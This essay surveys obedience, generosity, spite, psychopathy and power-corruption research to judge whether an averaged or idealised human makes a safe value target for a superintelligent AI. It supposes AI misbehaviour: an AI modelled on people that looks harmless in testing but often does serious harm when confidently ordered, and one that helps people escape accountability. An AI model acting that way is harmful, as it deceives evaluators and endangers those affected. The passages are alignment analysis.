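The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a different mock prison for a BBC series broadcast in 2002. (Alexander Haslam is not the Haslam who combined Milgram's data.) They assigned 15 men to be guards or prisoners and did not tell the guards how to behave. The guards were uncomfortable with their power and never became a united group. The prisoners overthrew them, and everyone tried to live as a commune. When the commune began to fail, some of the men planned a much harsher regime, and the researchers ended the study. According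 to Pacific Standard's *Rethinking the Classic ‘Obedience’ Studies*, Haslam and Reicher concluded that people do not slip automatically into a role and that tyranny depends on followers who believe in it. The study is a good counterexample to Zimbardo's theory, but it is weak support for a general theory because it involved only one group of 15 men, who knew they were on television.

### Obedience or belief in a cause

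Haslam and Reicher extended this account, which they call engaged followership, to Milgram's experiments. As Jarrett (2017) explains in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not*, it holds that people willingly do bad things when they think those things serve a worthy cause, which in Milgram's laboratory was science. It explains why people often stopped when the experimenter had left or when two experimenters disagreed, since in both cases the cause no longer had a clear representative.

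It also fits how people reacted to the prompts. If people simply obey, bare commands should work best, but David Kaposi, who has studied the recordings, writes for The Open University that participants invariably quit once they found the experimenter rude. However, Kaposi himself thinks that the polite phrase "Please continue", repeated each time someone raised a worry, gradually destroyed people's ability to object. In one session, a teacher asked whether the silent learner was all right, the experimenter answered only "Please continue", and the teacher announced 420 volts.

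A study that he published with David Sumeghy in 2026 raises a more serious problem for engaged followership. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the two listened to 136 complete sessions. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Nobody who reached 450 volts followed all five steps throughout. These teachers skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of their sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually refused, counting only the sequences before they refused. The obedient teachers' most common violation was to read the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't hear it and was bound to get another shock.

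People committed to the research would presumably have taken more care over it. But panic could also explain the broken rules, and Petrova notes that motives can't be determined from recordings. Other tests of engaged followership have also given mixed results. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* says that researchers have not always replicated the finding that people obey more when they identify with the experimenter. Some people may well have obeyed to serve science, and others because they couldn't get out of an awkward situation.

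### Seminarians in a hurry

People can also do harm by failing to help. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, and the others on careers for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

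Darley and Batson had told some students that they were late, some that they were just on time and some that they had a few minutes to spare. Among those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late (one student out of ten). Of the students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. With only 40 students in the study, that difference could be due to chance, but it is too large to treat as evidence that thinking about the parable had no effect.

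The late students may still have cared, but someone was waiting for them and they had to choose quickly between two obligations. Hurry is perhaps the easiest of these circumstances for idealisation to remove, since if everyone "thought faster", as Yudkowsky puts it, they would have time to notice the man and consider what he needed.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Laboratory experiments stop before anyone gets hurt, so historians have studied Reserve Police Battalion 101 to find out whether the same pressures explain murder. The battalion consisted of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942 it received orders to kill most of the Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any older men who did not feel up to the task. Only about a dozen accepted at first, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day. By the end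 of 1943 it had shot at least 38,000 Jews and helped to deport another 45,000 to the death camp at Treblinka.

Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), emphasised pressures that could affect almost any group. The policemen did not want to look weak or leave the killing to their comrades, they deferred to authority, and killing became easier with practice. He estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of shooting, either before or during the massacre. He drew on Milgram and Zimbardo but recognised that the policemen's situation differed from an experiment in many ways, including their exposure to years of racist propaganda.

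Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), used many of the same interrogation records but reached a different conclusion. Trapp had let the men refuse, so Goldhagen argued that those who went ahead must have thought the killing was right. He attributed this to a murderous antisemitism that he believed was widespread in Germany. As evidence, he cited cruelty that nobody had ordered and photographs the men took as souvenirs. He rejected the men's excuses unless other evidence supported them, because they were speaking to prosecutors. Browning replied that people of other nationalities had also taken part in the killing, including some Luxembourgers in the battalion, so a specifically German hatred could not be the whole explanation.

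Browning's explanation relies more on circumstances than Goldhagen's, and it is more worrying for the proposal to use an average human as the target. If Browning is right, the killing came largely from tendencies that most people share, and averaging over humankind would preserve them. Goldhagen attributes much of the killing to a hatred that was unusually strong in one country, which averaging would dilute.

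Later perpetrators have given accounts closer to Browning's. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* discusses the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar's interviews with people who took part in the mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda. Many said they were following orders, and Caspar argues that they should often be believed. Goldhagen's caution still applies, because killers have strong reasons to blame someone else.

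### How much circumstances explain

Psychologists often express the size of an effect as a correlation, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. *One Hundred Years of Social Psychology Quantitatively Described* (Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota, 2003) collected 322 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They covered more than 25,000 studies and eight million people, and the average correlation was 0.21. If half of all people did some harmful thing, and half of all people were under a particular pressure, a correlation of 0.21 would mean that about 60% of the people under pressure did it, compared with about 40% of the others.

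Milgram's effects were larger. Compared with the usual baseline, the counts in the table give a correlation of 0.33 for making the teacher hold the learner's hand to the plate, 0.55 for having two peers refuse, and 0.64 for letting the teacher choose the voltage. Experiments become famous partly because their effects are unusually large, so they are a poor guide to how strongly circumstances affect behaviour in general. (The average of 0.21 covers the whole field, including research on personality, so it isn't a pure measure of circumstances either.)

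Even in Milgram's laboratory, circumstances left much of the variation in obedience unexplained. Haslam and colleagues coded 14 features of the different versions of the experiment, and by one common measure these accounted for about 30% of the variation in who obeyed. In the baseline version, 25 people obeyed and 15 refused, though the situation was meant to be the same for everyone. Purely situational theories can't explain why some people refused, an objection made in Lawfare. Some of the difference must come from chance, from what people believed about the shocks, and from lasting differences in character.

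The evidence shows that circumstances can greatly increase the harm ordinary people do. We can't tell from it whether circumstances cause most of the world's harm, because nobody has measured how often people face each kind of pressure and how much harm they do without it.

### What philosophers concluded about character

Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), used Milgram's experiments and the seminarian study to argue that people explain far too much behaviour by character. He suggested that character traits, as ordinarily understood, might not exist. John Doris, who later co-wrote the defence of Milgram, took a narrower position in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepted local traits, such as being helpful when not in a hurry, but denied that most people are reliably compassionate across very different situations.

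One of Doris's main examples is a 1972 study in which Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. A later attempt to repeat the experiment found no such effect. Doris's argument does not depend on this study, but trivial influences on moral behaviour now look less powerful.

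Defenders of character often reply that virtue is rare. Aristotle never expected most people to be reliably brave or kind, so it is unsurprising that most people fail a hard test. Gopal Sreenivasan and Rachana Kamtekar argue that the experimenters assumed participants shared their view of the situation. A man who keeps pressing the switches in Milgram's experiment may believe he is keeping a promise, and Milgram suggested that participants felt obliged to help with a study they had agreed to join. Others object that one afternoon in a laboratory reveals little about a person's character.

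Christian Miller takes a position between the two camps. He thinks most people have mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices and lead them to behave well in some circumstances and badly in others. Recordings of Milgram's sessions fit this idea. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light* (Dolan, 2016) reports that people who went to the end had also resisted along the way.

None of these positions helps the argument for an average human much. If Doris is right, typical people have no general goodness for the builders to extract, only many local tendencies to behave well or badly. If virtue is rare, a typical human doesn't have it. Miller's mixed traits would make the average human decent in some circumstances and dangerous in others. The philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a good character, but mostly agree that the ordinary person's good behaviour is fragile.

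### Two conclusions about the average human

A supporter of the average human could argue that Milgram's participants were decent people in a bad situation. They didn't want the learner to suffer, they were distressed when he seemed to, and nearly all of them stayed below the maximum when they could choose the shock level. On this view, their behaviour would be mild without the experimenter.

But readiness to obey harmful orders was typical of these people too, so averaging wouldn't remove it. In the 1963 version, the 40 men's highest shocks averaged 405 volts, within the range labelled "Danger: Severe Shock". The 14 who refused to continue were the unusual ones, and averaging mostly cancels them out.

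The supporter's conclusion and this one apply to different versions of the proposal. Averaged preferences over outcomes might be fairly kind, because most of the men would presumably have preferred the learner to be unhurt. A constructed average human with typical traits would be deferential as well as kind. If the builders inferred preferences from people's behaviour, even the averaged preferences would depend on which situations they had observed. Builders who observed the men under orders might infer that the men preferred shocking the learner to walking out.

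Watching people behave well for a long time would not reveal the problem. Suppose people choose freely 99% of the time and are under orders the other 1%, and do serious harm at the rates Milgram found, 2.5% when free and 62.5% under orders. An observer would see harm on only 3.1% of occasions. An AI modelled on these people could look nearly harmless in testing and still often do serious harm when someone confidently ordered it to.

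Some of an AI's likely circumstances resemble the versions of Milgram's experiment in which the most people obeyed. It might never meet the people it affected, and it might act through others, as in the version where 37 of 40 participants went along while someone else pressed the switch. It might have no equals who could refuse alongside it. But it might also have nobody urging it to do harm, and removing that pressure lowered obedience more than anything else Milgram tried. He didn't test the separate question of what great power does to people.

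The builders could try to place the idealised human in good circumstances, for example by asking what people would want if they had plenty of time, could hear from everyone affected, and were free to refuse. But somebody would have to decide which circumstances count as good, and people disagree about that. A soldier might say he judges best under discipline, and a believer might say she judges best among fellow believers.

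Changing the circumstances in which people state their preferences would not be enough if the AI then acted with the same dispositions in other circumstances. The builders would also need to correct its obedience and conformity, but they couldn't simply remove them. Milgram pointed out that social life depends on obedience, which can serve kindness as well as cruelty. An AI that ignored all instructions would be dangerous in a different way. The correction would have to separate deserved from misplaced trust, which is hard because Milgram's participants had some reason to trust the experimenter. The study had a reputable university behind it and a scientific purpose, and they were assured that the shocks would do no permanent damage.

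How hard the correction is depends partly on why people comply. A policeman who shot people because he was afraid of looking weak might wish he had been braver, and idealisation could build on that wish. A policeman who thought he was doing his duty would have no such wish until he changed his mind about what his duty was.

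## How kind people are and how widely they differ

Milgram's participants were under orders. In other experiments, nobody tells people what to do, and the strangers they deal with usually can't reward or punish them. These experiments give a better idea of what ordinary people want when they are under little outside pressure, and of how much they differ in kindness.

### Sharing money with strangers

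In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish person would keep everything. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money, but they varied widely. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

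An AI that acted on averaged preferences would not necessarily copy the 28%. Suppose Ana and Ben would each like to keep 72 euros out of 100 and give 28 to the other. If each person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their favourite division, their averaged preferences favour an even split. But if everyone in the population would like to keep 72 euros and give 28 to a stranger outside it, their averaged preferences also favour giving the stranger 28.

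People's generosity also depends on what else they could do with the money. In some versions of the game, the dictator may take money from the stranger as well as give it. Engel found that this option had no significant effect, but a 2014 reanalysis of his data by Zhang and Ortmann found that it clearly reduced giving, though his other results held up. Some people who give in the ordinary game may only be avoiding the meanest choice available. Builders who measured generosity with the ordinary game could therefore overestimate it, which matters because an AI could do far worse things than keep the money.

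*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025) describes an experiment in which 7,978 participants were more generous when researchers told them how their choices would affect others than when they could avoid finding out. People prone to guilt responded more strongly to this information, while being observed by strangers made almost no difference. This suggests that much everyday kindness comes from conscience, though a stranger's disapproval is a mild threat compared with losing a job or going to prison.

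Men and women differ only slightly in generosity. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020), in *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, combined raw data from 53 studies and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men, or 3.1 points more without the games in which people had to give everything or nothing. Both differences are much smaller than the gap between the third of people who give nothing and the sixth who give half.

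### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know they are being studied. To avoid this problem, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries for *Civic honesty around the globe*. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards, a shopping list and usually a key. Some also held local money worth $13.45. An assistant gave the wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, theatre or public office, claimed to have found it in the street, and left in a hurry. The researchers waited 100 days to see whether the employee would email the owner.

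Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, some wallets held a larger sum, $94.15. The rate in those countries rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. A group of 299 ordinary people predicted the opposite, that Americans would report 73% of the empty wallets but only 55% of the fullest ones. Leading economists also failed to predict the increase.

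Cohn and colleagues found little sign that fear of punishment explained the result, since security cameras, bystanders and differences in American lost-property laws did not account for it. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which is useful only to the owner, so some of them evidently cared about the owner. Survey respondents also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. The researchers concluded that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that as the sum rises, this dislike can grow faster than the temptation to keep it.

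A hotel clerk might return a wallet because she cares about its owner or only because she doesn't want to be a thief. Concern for the owner would carry over more easily to an AI's target. If she only wants to avoid being a thief, her preference is about herself, and an AI could respect it by taking the wallet without involving her.

The results don't show that most people are honest everywhere. Employees failed to report about half of the wallets that contained money, and dealing with lost property may have been part of their job. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, but some of this variation may reflect how people communicate. In a Chinese replication, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got a similar rate of emails but recovered many more wallets than the emails suggested, because employees had kept them safe. They attributed this to China's collectivist culture.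 Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn replied that the link between collectivism and keeping wallets safe disappeared when they corrected a statistical error. The lack of emails may have a simpler explanation. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, by Hung, Yiu and colleagues, reports that people in China are much more likely to put WeChat than email on their belongings as contact information.

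### Kindness around the world

In the largest recent study, *Homo cooperans* (2026), about two-thirds of 101,123 people in 125 countries chose to give something up to cooperate with an anonymous stranger from their own country. The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) gives the exact figure as 69% and reports that participants guessed only 47% of their compatriots would cooperate. Participants' choices depended on what they expected of others and on what they thought people ought to do, as well as on their own preferences, so the 69% isn't a pure measure of kindness.

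People expected less honesty and cooperation than researchers found, but Milgram's students expected far less obedience than he found. Perhaps people underestimate how decently others behave when no one is pressuring them and overestimate how decently they behave under pressure.

All the strangers in the cooperation study were compatriots, which may matter. In a 25-nation study that psychologists at the University of Cologne published in 2025, people cared more about outcomes for foreigners whose countries they saw as similar to their own. Averaging across nations may partly cancel this favouritism, since each nation favours different countries, but it won't help beings that everyone finds strange.

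Falk, Becker and colleagues measured altruism in 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90% of the world's population (*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, 2018). They asked how willing people were to give to good causes without getting anything back, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros or a comparable local sum. The questions were hypothetical, but the researchers chose them because the answers had predicted what people did with real money in earlier experiments. In the survey, more altruistic people were also more likely to donate, volunteer and help strangers.

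Only 12.3% of the variation in altruism was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. This helps averaging, because the deviations of two people in the same country from the world average have a correlation of only about 0.12. If the 76 countries were equally large and independent of one another, averaging everyone would reduce a typical deviation to about a twenty-fifth of its size. Real countries differ in size and influence one another, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

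Falk and colleagues set the world average to zero, so their scores show how people differ but not how generous the average person is. The builders therefore can't use the survey to judge whether the average is kind enough. The survey also measured how willing people are to take revenge or punish unfairness, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Countries with higher scores on this measure had more frequent armed conflicts.

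### Paying to hurt people

Some people will give up money to make a stranger poorer. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let participants "burn" one another's earnings at a cost to themselves, and most burned at least some. Richer participants lost more to burning. Many burners, especially those the experiment had disadvantaged, seemed to care whether the others deserved their money, so envy and a sense of justice are hard to separate in this experiment.

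*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), by Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh, tested whether people would harm each other without unfairness as an excuse. Two people received money, and each could destroy some of the other's without gaining anything. They seldom did so when the destruction was visible, but they did so in almost 40% of decisions when it could pass for a random loss and they had no need to fear retaliation. This is a worry for using the average human as a target, because an AI might act on preferences that people normally hide.

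Other people punish generosity. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same game with comparable groups of students in 16 cities. Each member of a group of four got 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but gained the group 0.6 overall. In some rounds, players could then pay one token to deduct three from another member.

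In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also heavily punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. In some places, generous players received as much punishment as selfish ones, and the chance to punish did not increase cooperation. The researchers found more of this behaviour where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating. Some of it may have been revenge by players who suspected that generous players had punished them earlier.

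These experiments show that hostile preferences extend beyond a few cruel people, at least when the stakes are small. But someone who would destroy a stranger's five euros may not want the stranger to starve. If an ordinary person gains 1 unit from a stranger's small loss and would lose 100 from the stranger's death, an average of such people would want strangers to suffer small losses but not to die. Nobody has run the experiment with larger harms, so the builders would have to guess how spite changes with the stakes.

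### Lasting differences in antisocial behaviour

Serious cruelty seems to be much less common than spite. Psychologists use the term psychopathy for a combination of traits including callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. With the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which trained assessors complete and many researchers regard as the standard, the figure was 1.2%. Out of eight billion people, these percentages would be 360 million and 96 million. People have psychopathic traits to different degrees, so researchers must choose a cut-off.

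Family studies suggest that some of these differences are inherited. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman pooled 51 twin and adoption studies in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior* (2002). They attributed about 41% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes, 16% to surroundings that siblings share, and 43% to everything else, including individual experiences and measurement error. These percentages describe differences between people in the populations studied, not how much of any one person's behaviour is genetic, and they don't mean that antisocial behaviour is fixed.

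Bad circumstances can have a lasting effect on someone's character. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* describes a study of 1.8 million people in 183 countries. People tended to have higher levels of traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism if their country had suffered more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about 20 years earlier. The link was moderate, and a correlation can't prove that the conditions caused the traits. If they did, the argument that ordinary people do harm because of their circumstances needs correcting, because the traits may remain after the circumstances improve.

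Crime records give the clearest evidence that a few people do much of the violence. In *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime convictions* (2014), Örjan Falk (not the Falk who led the altruism survey) and colleagues used Swedish registers of convictions from 1973 to 2004 to study 2.4 million people born between 1958 and 1980. Only 3.9% had been convicted of a violent crime, and the 1% of the population with three or more such convictions accounted for 63% of all violent crime convictions.

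Bad luck can't explain this concentration. If everyone had faced the same risk, and one conviction didn't make another more likely, about 25 of the 2.4 million would have had three or more violent convictions. The registers contained over 24,000 such people. They were more likely than other violent offenders to be male, to have a personality disorder, to have committed drug offences, and to have had their first violent conviction before the age of 19. Some of these factors are closer to lasting circumstances than to character, and a conviction can ruin someone's prospects and lead to another crime. But brief pressures of the kind Milgram studied, which might affect anyone, are clearly not the main cause of violent crime in peacetime Sweden.

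This weakens the claim that bad circumstances cause most of the harm ordinary people do, since most people rarely commit serious violence in any circumstances they ordinarily meet. It also strengthens the case for averaging. If each of the violent 1% would gain one unit from a more violent world, the other 99% outweigh them if each would lose more than 1/99 of a unit. A constructed average human would also be close to the majority. If violent people score 100 on a scale of aggression and everyone else scores 10, the average is 10.9.

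Averaging does less to reduce the harm that the other 99% do. The Swedish registers don't cover legal harm or mass killing under orders, such as the killings by Reserve Police Battalion 101. An average human who would never rob anyone might still go along with an atrocity.

### Whether power corrupts

An AI acting on average human values would have much more power than any clerk or laboratory volunteer. Yudkowsky argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that people evolved to be corrupted by power. In his account, a rebel sincerely believes he would rule better than the present leaders and benefit the tribe, but once he is in charge, other instincts lead him to benefit himself. He needn't have planned this, because the pattern would spread as long as ancestors who behaved this way had more descendants.

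Yudkowsky concludes that people should distrust their own reasons for seizing power, however noble they seem, and should follow a rule against cheating to get it. He doesn't think a friendly AI needs the same rule. The tendency to be corrupted by power depends on particular circuits in the human brain, so he thinks an AI wouldn't develop it by accident.

This fits badly with Yudkowsky's 2001 plan to base the AI's morality on complex traits that nearly all humans share. If corruption by power is an evolved human adaptation, it is one of those traits. It wouldn't appear in the AI spontaneously, but builders who copied a typical human mind would copy it too. Yudkowsky could reply that people disapprove of corruption, so idealisation would remove it.

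History seems to support his pessimism. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, a forum post about training AIs, calls every autocracy an experiment in giving a human near-absolute power, and says almost all of them turned out very badly for everyone but the autocrat and his close relatives. But these experiments have serious flaws. Autocrats aren't a random sample of people, and ruthless people are probably better at becoming one. Autocrats also have rivals who may kill them, so even a fairly decent ruler has reasons to be violent. The record therefore shows that unchecked rulers are dangerous, but not how much their power changed them.

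Laboratory experiments can assign power at random, but some well-known results haven't replicated. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember having power over someone, and others to remember someone having power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Those who had remembered being powerful were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else. The psychologists took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing another's point of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the test at many universities in *Many Labs 3* (2016) and found no such effect. Another popular claim is that standing in an expansive pose changes hormones and makes people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this on 200 people in 2015 and found neither effect.

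Experiments with real money and real control over others are more convincing. *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, describes experiments in which leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. Some options raised the leader's pay but cost the group more than the leader gained. Leaders chose these more often if they had more followers or more options. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. The two results conflict on whether good character is enough to keep power from corrupting people.

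Wealth is a weaker form of power, and its effects look mixed too. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that upper-class Americans behaved less ethically than others, for example by cutting off drivers at a junction. But *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences*, a study of 76 countries, found that in 69 of them people with higher incomes were more willing to return favours. This is only a correlation, and being more financially comfortable isn't the same as having control over others.

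### People in public office

Comparing election winners with losers helps separate the effect of holding office from the kind of person who seeks it. In *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared the declared wealth of Indian parliamentary candidates. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of runners-up, even in very close elections, where winning was partly luck. Most of the gain went to ministers. In *MPs for Sale?* (2009), Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found that serving in the British parliament almost doubled Conservatives' wealth at death but had no clear effect on Labour members' wealth. Much of the Conservatives' gain seems to have come from legal, well-paid outside jobs.

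Office-holders behave better when somebody can remove them. Using audits of Brazilian towns, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors who could stand for re-election stole or misused 27% less money than mayors in their final term (*Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, 2011). Final-term mayors still faced courts and newspapers, so the figure probably understates the full effect of accountability.

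*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), by Fisman and Edward Miguel, examines a case with almost no accountability. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because they had immunity. Diplomats from countries with more corruption left more fines unpaid, while some delegations, such as Norway's and Sweden's, left none. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates, unpaid fines quickly fell by about 98%.

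### What carries over from powerful people to an AI

Unlike a human in power, an AI that acts on a human's idealised preferences has no testosterone, relatives to enrich or rivals who might kill it, unless its builders give it something similar. Averaging people's preferences also largely cancels their selfish wishes, because each favours a different person. Most of the evidence about leaders enriching themselves therefore doesn't apply to averaged preferences, but it may apply to a constructed average human, because a single mind with typical instincts would have a self to favour.

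The evidence about accountability carries over more easily. A mayor who steals less only because he wants to be re-elected would still prefer to steal and be re-elected. An AI that could give him both would have no reason to copy his restraint, so the diplomats' parking before 2002 is a better guide to the preferences it would find than their parking afterwards. The missing restraint would matter most for those whose preferences aren't included in the average, such as animals or newly created minds, whose retaliation nobody in the average has ever had to fear.

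*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist about this problem in an AI with instincts modelled on human ones. The pessimist says that people are honest because they can always imagine being found out, whereas a superintelligence could rule that out. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues, and may even care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom no plot could deceive or brainwash. The pessimist answers that such pride fades without occasional contact with people who can object. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

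The wallet and guilt experiments give the optimist some support, since it made little difference whether cameras or strangers were watching. But the participants had spent their lives among people who could catch and shame them. The experiments can't show how long their consciences would last if nobody could ever catch or shame them again.

Idealisation could also give Fred power, though he has almost none today. Suppose the builders work out his idealised preferences by simulating a Fred who gets years of education and learns that a superintelligence will act on his conclusions. If he believes it will act on his alone, he has more power than any autocrat in history, and his values might change as he gets used to that power. If he knows that his conclusions will be averaged with those of eight billion people, he has hardly more power than a voter.

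## What idealisation does to selfish and hostile preferences

Averaging can't remove a fault that nearly everyone shares, such as obeying harmful orders or not caring about beings nobody has met, so the argument for an average human relies on idealisation to correct these faults. Yudkowsky divided idealisation into several steps, each of which corrects different faults and can also make some people's preferences worse.

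### More facts

Yudkowsky's test case is Fred's plan to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. If that were his real reason and it were untrue, learning the facts would make Fred lose interest in killing Steve, just as he lost interest in box A.

Plenty of hostility depends on false beliefs. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had heard years of racist propaganda before they shot anyone. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) give the example of Johnny, who wants to worship Jesus, and Abir, who wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their desires might move closer together.

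Knowing more facts might also reduce selfishness. In the guilt experiment across 20 countries, people were more generous when they couldn't avoid learning how their choices affected others. Someone who knew everything the AI knew would also know these effects.

But a sadist already knows that his victim is in pain, and enjoys hurting him for that reason. Learning some facts would even remove a restraint. A clerk who returns wallets because he thinks God is watching might stop if he lost his faith.

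### Better reasoning

Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of faster thinking with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, this person would see that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. Such thinking improves people's plans without changing their aims. A robber who only wanted money would stop once he saw that the AI could provide it, but Fred might find a neater way to kill Steve.

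Reasoning can change people's aims if it exposes a conflict between them. Muehlhauser and Helm describe research suggesting that the brain has more than one system for valuing things. An older system repeats whatever worked before, even in very different situations, while a newer one works out the consequences of each option. People may choose inconsistently because the older system sometimes overrides the newer one, so an AI's builders might get more consistent values by using the newer system alone. That could remove the impulse to punch someone in anger, and perhaps the habit of obeying an experimenter's orders, but it wouldn't remove the intention to commit a murder planned for months.

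It is also unclear whether people reason to find out what is right. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people mostly reach moral judgements through emotional intuition and then reason like lawyers to defend them. Haidt allows exceptions when people have enough time, want to be accurate and have no earlier judgement to defend. Making Fred think faster gives him the time but not the desire to be accurate, so he might only get better at arguing for killing Steve.

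### The character people wish they had

In Yudkowsky's story, the AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that his talk of protecting others is an excuse for hatred. But Fred disapproves of killing out of hatred, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that he will stop believing in celestial beings, but that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years. It then works out that if Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves Steve's murder out of Fred's volition, although Fred might need a lot of education and argument before he agreed.

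Idealising people by giving them the character they wish they had can change preferences that rest on no mistake of fact. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine Anthony, a sociopath who reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help people as others do. More information about other people's suffering might not make Anthony care, but giving him the character he wishes he had would make him kinder.

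People can also wish to be worse. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, discusses Huck's decision to help Jim escape from slavery. Huck does it out of friendship and against his conscience, since he believes he is robbing Jim's owner. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who regarded SS men's sympathy for their victims as a weakness to overcome. If an AI gave each of them the character he approves of, Huck would hand Jim over and Himmler would feel no pity. More facts and better reasoning might change their moral beliefs first, but if they didn't, this step would remove the sympathy that is the best thing about each of them.

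In the version of the story in Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the same reasoning counts against Fred's wish to marry Susie. Most readers will be glad if the AI ignores Fred's wish to kill but alarmed if it ignores his wish to marry, because they already think that murder is wrong and that marrying for sex appeal is Fred's own business. Nothing in the extrapolation gives the AI these judgements. Goertzel adds that a single setting in the procedure could determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

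Part of the difference is that Steve objects to the murder, while the wedding may have no objectors. Yudkowsky considers the murder only in terms of what would help Fred, but an AI acting for everybody would also have to consider Steve's preferences. Yudkowsky also thought that a good outcome would have a few background rules that people could understand, rather than an AI optimising every detail of their lives, and people would probably want to be free to marry unwisely. This is a fair answer to Goertzel, but it means that Steve's safety depends more on the AI considering his preferences than on it idealising Fred's.

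### Growing up with others

Yudkowsky expected people to become nicer by spending time with others. Fred might come to like Steve if they worked together for ten years. But if Fred spent those years among people who hate Steve, he might never come to like him.

Yudkowsky allows that humanity's volition might exclude some influences, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. But to exclude an influence because it makes people nastier, the AI needs a standard of nastiness, and the extrapolation that would produce one isn't finished.

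### The charge that people are bad

Yudkowsky answers the charge that other people are "no-good rotten bastards" by saying that the critic's own standard of niceness also came from a human mind. Critics of CEV tend to imagine a horrible outcome and recoil from it. He says the AI would extrapolate the part of the critic that recoils, not the part that imagined the horror.

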